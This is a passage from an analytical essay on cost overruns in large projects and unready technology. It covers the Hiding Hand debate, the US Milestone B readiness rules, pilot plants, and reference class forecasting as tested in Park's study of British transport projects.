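Flyvbjerg published a version of the argument in *World Development* as *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (2016), and three scholars replied. According to Flyvbjerg's *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018), Philipp Lepenies denied that the Hiding Hand was a testable theory and cited the paper mill as a success. Graham Room argued that a project's wider effects on development matter more than its direct costs and benefits, but agreed that Hirschman had too little evidence.

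Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, accepted that Hirschman's Hiding Hand could be tested but called Flyvbjerg's version a straw man, because it ignored benefits over a project's whole life and the problem-solving that Hirschman cared about. In 161 projects financed by the World Bank, Ika found that the Hiding Hand was more common than its opposite.

Flyvbjerg answered that Ika's figures came from project supervisors, who had picked a project they remembered and rated its performance on a seven-point scale. Ika had also counted four of the seven points as success and only three as failure. The uneven scale can't explain much, because supervisors who answered at random would have produced only four successes for every three failures, while Ika reported about four cases of the Hiding Hand for each case of its opposite. The reliance on memory is a more serious problem, because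 people tend to remember their own work kindly. Ika also found the opposite of the Hiding Hand in only 3% of projects, so a ratio of four to one would put the Hiding Hand at about 12%, well short of Hirschman's claim that it "typically" occurs.

Wider benefits don't make up for the average project's cost overrun. Flyvbjerg cites a review of transport projects which found that wider effects, where they exist, usually add 10% to 20% to the benefits. In the 327 projects, benefits averaged 89% of the forecast and costs 153%. Adding 20% to the benefits would raise them to only 107% of the forecast.

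Whether the Hiding Hand helps may depend on the type of project. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins found in *A test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand principle in World Bank-financed hydropower projects* that the helpful version was more common among the dams they studied. Flyvbjerg himself accepts that the Hiding Hand operates in about a fifth of projects, and agrees with Ika that it would be worth finding out when. The Karnaphuli mill did not stay a success, and Ika called it "a disastrous development failure".

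Most of these projects were railways, bridges and dams, so they provide little evidence about unready technology. The chemical plants RAND studied are more relevant, but they also did worse than expected on cost and output. Laser fusion fits Hirschman's story better, since a far too optimistic estimate helped start a programme that eventually reached ignition.

The Nautilus and the plutonium bomb don't fit Hirschman's account well. His planners succeed because they have spent too much to walk away, so they have to find a solution. Los Alamos and Rickover's team were committed to a goal but not to a particular design. They knew that something would probably go wrong, and had paid for an alternative before they knew what the problem would be.

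## Whether the remedies work

Few organisations can pay for several routes to the same goal, as the Manhattan Project did. Most rely on cheaper rules, which are to refuse to start until the technology has reached a set level of readiness, to build a small version first, or to correct the estimate using the record of similar projects. There is limited evidence that projects went better after people adopted these rules, although they all sound sensible.

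### A legal gate for weapons

In January 2006 a US law set conditions that a major weapon programme has to meet before it is approved for full development, a decision called Milestone B. In the version in the U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* (2016), the official in charge had to rely on an independent review and certify that the technology had worked in a relevant environment, which is level 6 on the readiness scale. The official could waive this requirement for critical national security reasons but could not delegate that decision, and later budget documents had to state prominently that the programme had not met the conditions.

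It is hard to tell whether the law reduced cost growth, because it covered every major programme and left no similar ones for comparison. The only evidence is the trend, which isn't encouraging. Twenty years later, GAO found that cost estimates had risen in the past year for 46 of 72 major programmes, fallen for 16 and stayed the same for 10. Some rose because the military ordered more, and the figures might have been worse without the law. The readiness level the law requires may also be one step too low, since GAO's 2006 comparison suggested that programmes starting at level 6 overran about as much as those starting below it.

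A gate can also reduce recorded cost growth without improving the engineering. If a programme spends four years maturing its technology before the official start, its first full estimate comes four years later, when engineers know more. Recorded cost growth then falls even if the weapon costs the same and is delivered on the same day.

In 2015 Congress created the fast track, which gave programmes a way around the gate. Under Defense Department policy, the fast track isn't for programmes that mainly develop technology, but it doesn't require mature technology either. GAO found that programmes on it generally start with technology at about level 5 or lower. One reason is that the department lacks a good place to finish developing a technology before a programme needs it, so programmes do that work on the fast track.

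In December 2024 Congress made the fast track permanent and "streamlined" the gate in the same act, according to Federal News Network's *Here are key acquisition provisions in 2025 NDAA*. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, no longer requires a certificate. Instead, the official must confirm that certain factors "were considered", and one of them is that the technology has worked in a relevant environment. The text no longer includes a waiver, perhaps because officials hardly need one now. An official could apparently find that the technology had not worked and approve the programme anyway, although the law still requires enough information to justify the decision. The list of factors doesn't include an independent review of the technology.

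GAO's July 2026 recommendation would close part of this gap. Under it, the department would require programmes that are meant to deliver quickly and combine several technologies either to start with only mature ones or to develop the immature ones separately. The department agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open. Agreement is weak evidence of change, because the department has not fully carried out many earlier GAO recommendations that it agreed to. Separate development would also need its own budget and managers, or work on the immature technology would stall.

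### What a readiness score leaves out

Programmes usually rate their critical technologies one at a time, so good scores can hide the difficulty of making the parts work together. The Air Force is replacing the radar on its B-52 bombers with an off-the-shelf model that already flies on some fighters. The cost per aircraft still rose more than 15% above the estimate, an increase the Air Force had to report to Congress in May 2025. Production will start nearly 31 months late, partly because the programme underestimated how complicated the installation kits were and how long they would take to fit. The Air Force has given up five of the 25 capabilities it wanted from the radar.

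The bomber's new engines, a modified commercial type, had a similar problem. Air flowed unevenly through their inlet, which engineers had to redesign.

A strict assessor might have caught both problems, because a readiness level applies to a design in a particular use, and a radar that works in a fighter still has to be shown to work in a B-52. But the radar is easier to rate than the installation. The department's new acquisition strategy suggests that assessments of fast-track prototypes could look only at integration. That would address this weakness but could miss immature parts.

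Scores can also rise because money depends on them. The people who rate a technology often want the programme to go ahead. The missile companies that gave higher ratings than the Army's own office may be an example. The removal of the independent review from the legal text therefore matters more than it may seem. Nobody knows how much this pressure inflates scores, because the only way to find out is to see which technologies fail.

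### What pilot plants deliver

A company with a new chemical process can build a complete pilot plant or a cheaper unit that contains only the new steps. The Merrow paper that measured cost growth per new step also compares the two for chemical processes:

| | Complete pilot plant | Partial test unit |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost (2024 dollars) | $59 million | $30 million |
| Median cost | $15 million | $8 million |
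| Average time to design and build | 18 months | 15 months |
| Average time from planning to the end of start-up | 29 months | 28 months |
| Supplied the essential data | 70% of the time | 40% of the time |

A partial unit costs less than a complete pilot plant, but it takes almost as long and fails more often than it succeeds. Suppose a company keeps building until it has its data, and each attempt succeeds at the rate in the table. If it builds only complete pilot plants, it will spend about $84 million and take 41 months on average. If it tries a partial unit first and then switches to complete plants, it will spend about $81 million and take 53 months, which is $3 million less but a year longer. In practice many companies don't try again. Merrow writes that a complete plant follows a disappointing partial one only when the development is well funded and disciplined.

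The table compares two groups of real projects, which is better evidence than a trend, but companies chose which kind to build. The table understates the advantage of complete plants if companies built them for their hardest processes, and overstates it if the companies that built them were careful and had plenty of money.

Even the complete pilot plants failed 30% of the time, which is reasonable for an experiment. Some processes don't need a pilot plant. Merrow's database includes a project that went successfully from the laboratory bench to a plant 350,000 times larger, though it had only two new steps and handled only liquids and gases. Companies most need pilot plants for processes that handle materials such as crushed ore or waste, but these pilots are also the hardest to afford, because they may have to be a tenth of full size or more to give accurate data.

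### Design margin in place of data

The aviation-fuel project that skipped its pilot plant shows that engineers tend to guess without one. Another company had already used the technology, but the team couldn't get that company's data. They had run their bench reactor only on laboratory-grade material, and nobody could list all the contaminants that real feedstock might contain. They therefore guessed how much extra catalyst to add, and they were still studying unexplained temperature spikes after design had begun.

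Design margin works when engineers know roughly what they are allowing for. If a pump might need to move between 100 and 120 litres a minute, they can buy one that moves 130. But extra catalyst helps only if the contaminant ruins catalyst slowly. If it ruins all the catalyst in a day, doubling the amount adds only one more day. Engineers also have to include the extra equipment in the heat and mass balance, which depends on the same missing data. According to a summary Merrow quotes, the usual result is an expensive, conservatively designed plant that does not work.

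Merrow's preferred remedy is a written register of missing data, which he calls a Basic Data Protocol. When a project begins, the team lists every technical fact it needs but lacks. For each one it records the source of the answer (a study, a simulation or a pilot plant), who is responsible and when the answer is expected. One team member follows up on the items. An ordinary design document describes what engineers have decided, so missing data is easy to overlook.

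One project planned to use wind power to make hydrogen and then turn it into a chemical that is easier to transport. Late in planning, somebody asked whether the chemical plant could slow down quickly enough when the wind dropped. If it couldn't, the project would need very expensive backup power or a different design. The answer already existed, but the team took more than six months to get it. With a register, the team would probably have raised the question earlier.

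Merrow calls the register the most effective tool his firm has seen for passing data from researchers to designers, but gives no figures comparing projects with and without one. He does report that each new process step reduces output more than twice as much when the owner's team lacks a function it needs, such as operations. A one-point improvement in his firm's measure of preparation is associated with about 3% less cost growth on a standard project and 9% less on one with five new steps. These are correlations, and a company that prepares well probably does other things well too.

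### Turning past overruns into a budget

Reference class forecasting applies the outside view as a calculation. The forecaster finds a set of similar finished projects, lists how far each one overran, and decides where the new project belongs in that list. Suppose ten past railways finished at these percentages over (or under) their estimates:

−10, 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 80, 150

If a company estimates that its own railway will cost $100 million, adding 20% gives it a budget of $120 million. That percentage would have covered the overruns on five of the ten projects in this list. Adding 40% would have covered seven, and adding 50% would have covered eight. The percentage added is called the uplift, and its size depends on how much risk the company accepts. A budget with an even chance of being enough is still too small on average, because one of the ten projects went so far over that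 the average overrun is 37.5%.

The UK made adjusting for optimism compulsory for large public projects in 2003. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* says that appraisers tend to be too optimistic and should explicitly adjust their estimates of cost, benefits and duration, using data from past or similar projects. The full text, *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*, gives standard percentages for broad types of project, for use by anyone without better evidence. These percentages come from a review by the engineering firm Mott MacDonald, which found that 50 large public projects had cost an average of 38% more than estimated.

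*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) is the main test of the rule. It covers 39 British transport projects that the government approved after 2003 and that finished before 2019. Their costs overran by 5% on average, compared with 38% before.

The smaller overruns reflect better forecasts and don't mean that projects became cheaper. A project that costs $138 million overruns a $100 million budget by 38%, but a $131 million budget by 5%. The more accurate forecast still helps a government decide whether to build at all.

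The before-and-after comparison is weaker than it looks. The government had destroyed its records of the older projects, so Park could compare the newer projects only with published averages. Those averages covered large public projects in general, while 35 of the 39 newer projects were roads, which tend to overrun less than railways. Park also left out cancelled projects and measured only the increases that came after the design was complete.

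Park therefore added a comparison group of 68 American transport projects, whose planners had used computer simulations instead. The British budgets should have been enough for half the projects, and 62% stayed within budget. The American budgets should have been enough for 70%, but only 53% stayed within budget. The American shortfall is too large to be luck. The British result could more easily be luck, because 39 projects that each had an even chance of staying within budget would do at least that well about one time in ten.

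The two countries' average overruns, 5.3% and 7.7%, do not differ significantly as measured. The gap becomes statistically significant only when Park raises the British budgets on paper by about a tenth, to match the American level of caution. For roads alone, it is not significant at the usual threshold. The comparison suggests that British budgets were about right and American ones too low, but the countries differ in many other ways.

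Other tests give mixed but generally favourable results, according to Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues' review of 61 articles, *Reference class forecasting*. In a study of 420 Turkish public buildings, the method gave the best forecasts before design, but simpler statistical methods did better afterwards. A study of Icelandic transport projects found no clear reason to adopt it, because existing forecasts were already good. Most such tests apply the method to finished projects, so they can't show how people behave once they know somebody will correct their figures.

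A planner who expects a 20% uplift can submit $83 million instead of $100 million and end up with about the same budget. If the planner doesn't offset the uplift, managers may spend it because it is there. Park's figures don't show whether a budget was accurate or was generous and spent in full.

The method's inventors and promoters disagree about how well it deals with strategic misrepresentation. Flyvbjerg thought it had little potential where politics is the main cause of low estimates. Kahneman told Park that it should work there too if an independent body does the check, because it relies on past results instead of the planner's story. Park's results fit Kahneman's view, but they don't show why the earlier estimates were low.

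### A class for something never built

Reference class forecasting is hard to apply to unready technology because it is unclear which past projects to compare it with. Cantarelli and colleagues mention a proposal to use the method for fusion power stations, which nobody has built. Suppose a developer estimates that one will cost $5 billion. If the reference class is nuclear power stations, which overran by 120% on average in Flyvbjerg's figures, the forecast is $11 billion. If the developer argues that factory-made modules make the station more like a solar farm, the uplift is only 1% and the forecast is $5.05 billion, so the developer has an incentive to choose solar farms.

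A narrow reference class is more relevant than a broad one, whose projects have widely different results, but it contains few projects. One solution is to group projects by their kind of novelty instead of by product. For example, no fusion power station exists, but many plants have had three untried steps. RAND's equations for first-of-a-kind plants are in effect a forecast from such a class. Even then, the most novel projects are scarce, and Merrow's database has only about 50.

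Another answer is to combine the reference class forecast with the project's own, giving more weight to the less uncertain one, as the correction for the optimizer's curse does. In one study in the review, the combination had a smaller error than either forecast alone. That study was a simulation, though, and for a new technology somebody still has to guess how uncertain each forecast is.

### Good projects refused

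A reference class doesn't show which of its members the new project will resemble, so relying on it can mean rejecting good projects along with bad ones. Suppose each of the ten railways had an estimate of $100 million and would bring in $130 million. Their average cost was $137.5 million, so a government that used the class would refuse them all. That would avoid $200 million of losses on the four worst, but give up $125 million of gains on the five best. Refusing all ten is the better decision overall because it avoids a net loss of $75 million, though half the promoters could truthfully say that their railway would have paid off.

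This seems to happen in practice. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, in which the method would have stopped some dams that lost money but also some worthwhile ones. The researchers concluded that the method did not improve the economic performance of the projects as a group. A pilot plant or a test can separate good projects from bad ones, which a reference class can't do, but it costs money and takes two years or more.

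### Outside estimates, staged money and scored forecasts

Independent estimates are useful only if decision-makers have to take them into account. The managers of the Curiosity rover and of several Air Force programmes had more realistic figures from outsiders but chose their own. Under current US law, the Pentagon's independent cost office should agree to the cost and schedule estimates considered at Milestone B. This makes it harder to get a low estimate approved, but there is no comparison group to show how much difference it makes.

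Under stage-by-stage funding, the sponsor pays for one phase at a time and can stop after each. The orbital spaceplane is the best argument for this approach, since the government stopped before paying to build one. But reviews alone don't stop a project. The Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on a new control system for GPS satellites before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025.

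Sometimes the sponsor wants to stop a project and can't. In 2025 the Defense Department announced that it would cancel the E-7A, a radar aircraft, and the Air Force slowed the work. Congress then barred the department from spending money to end the programme and gave the programme more funds. Congress may have been right about the aircraft, but a company or agency that plans to rely on staged funding should first find out who can overrule a decision to stop.

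Of these three remedies, scoring forecasts afterwards has the best experimental support, because software professionals who learned the result after each task gradually gave more realistic ranges. It also costs little, but somebody has to keep the forecasts. Britain's government normally keeps such records for about six years, so Park couldn't examine the older projects. A large project can easily take longer than that to build. The Pentagon did not issue its usual full set of cost reports to Congress for 2024, so GAO had to use figures from December 2023 for some programmes.
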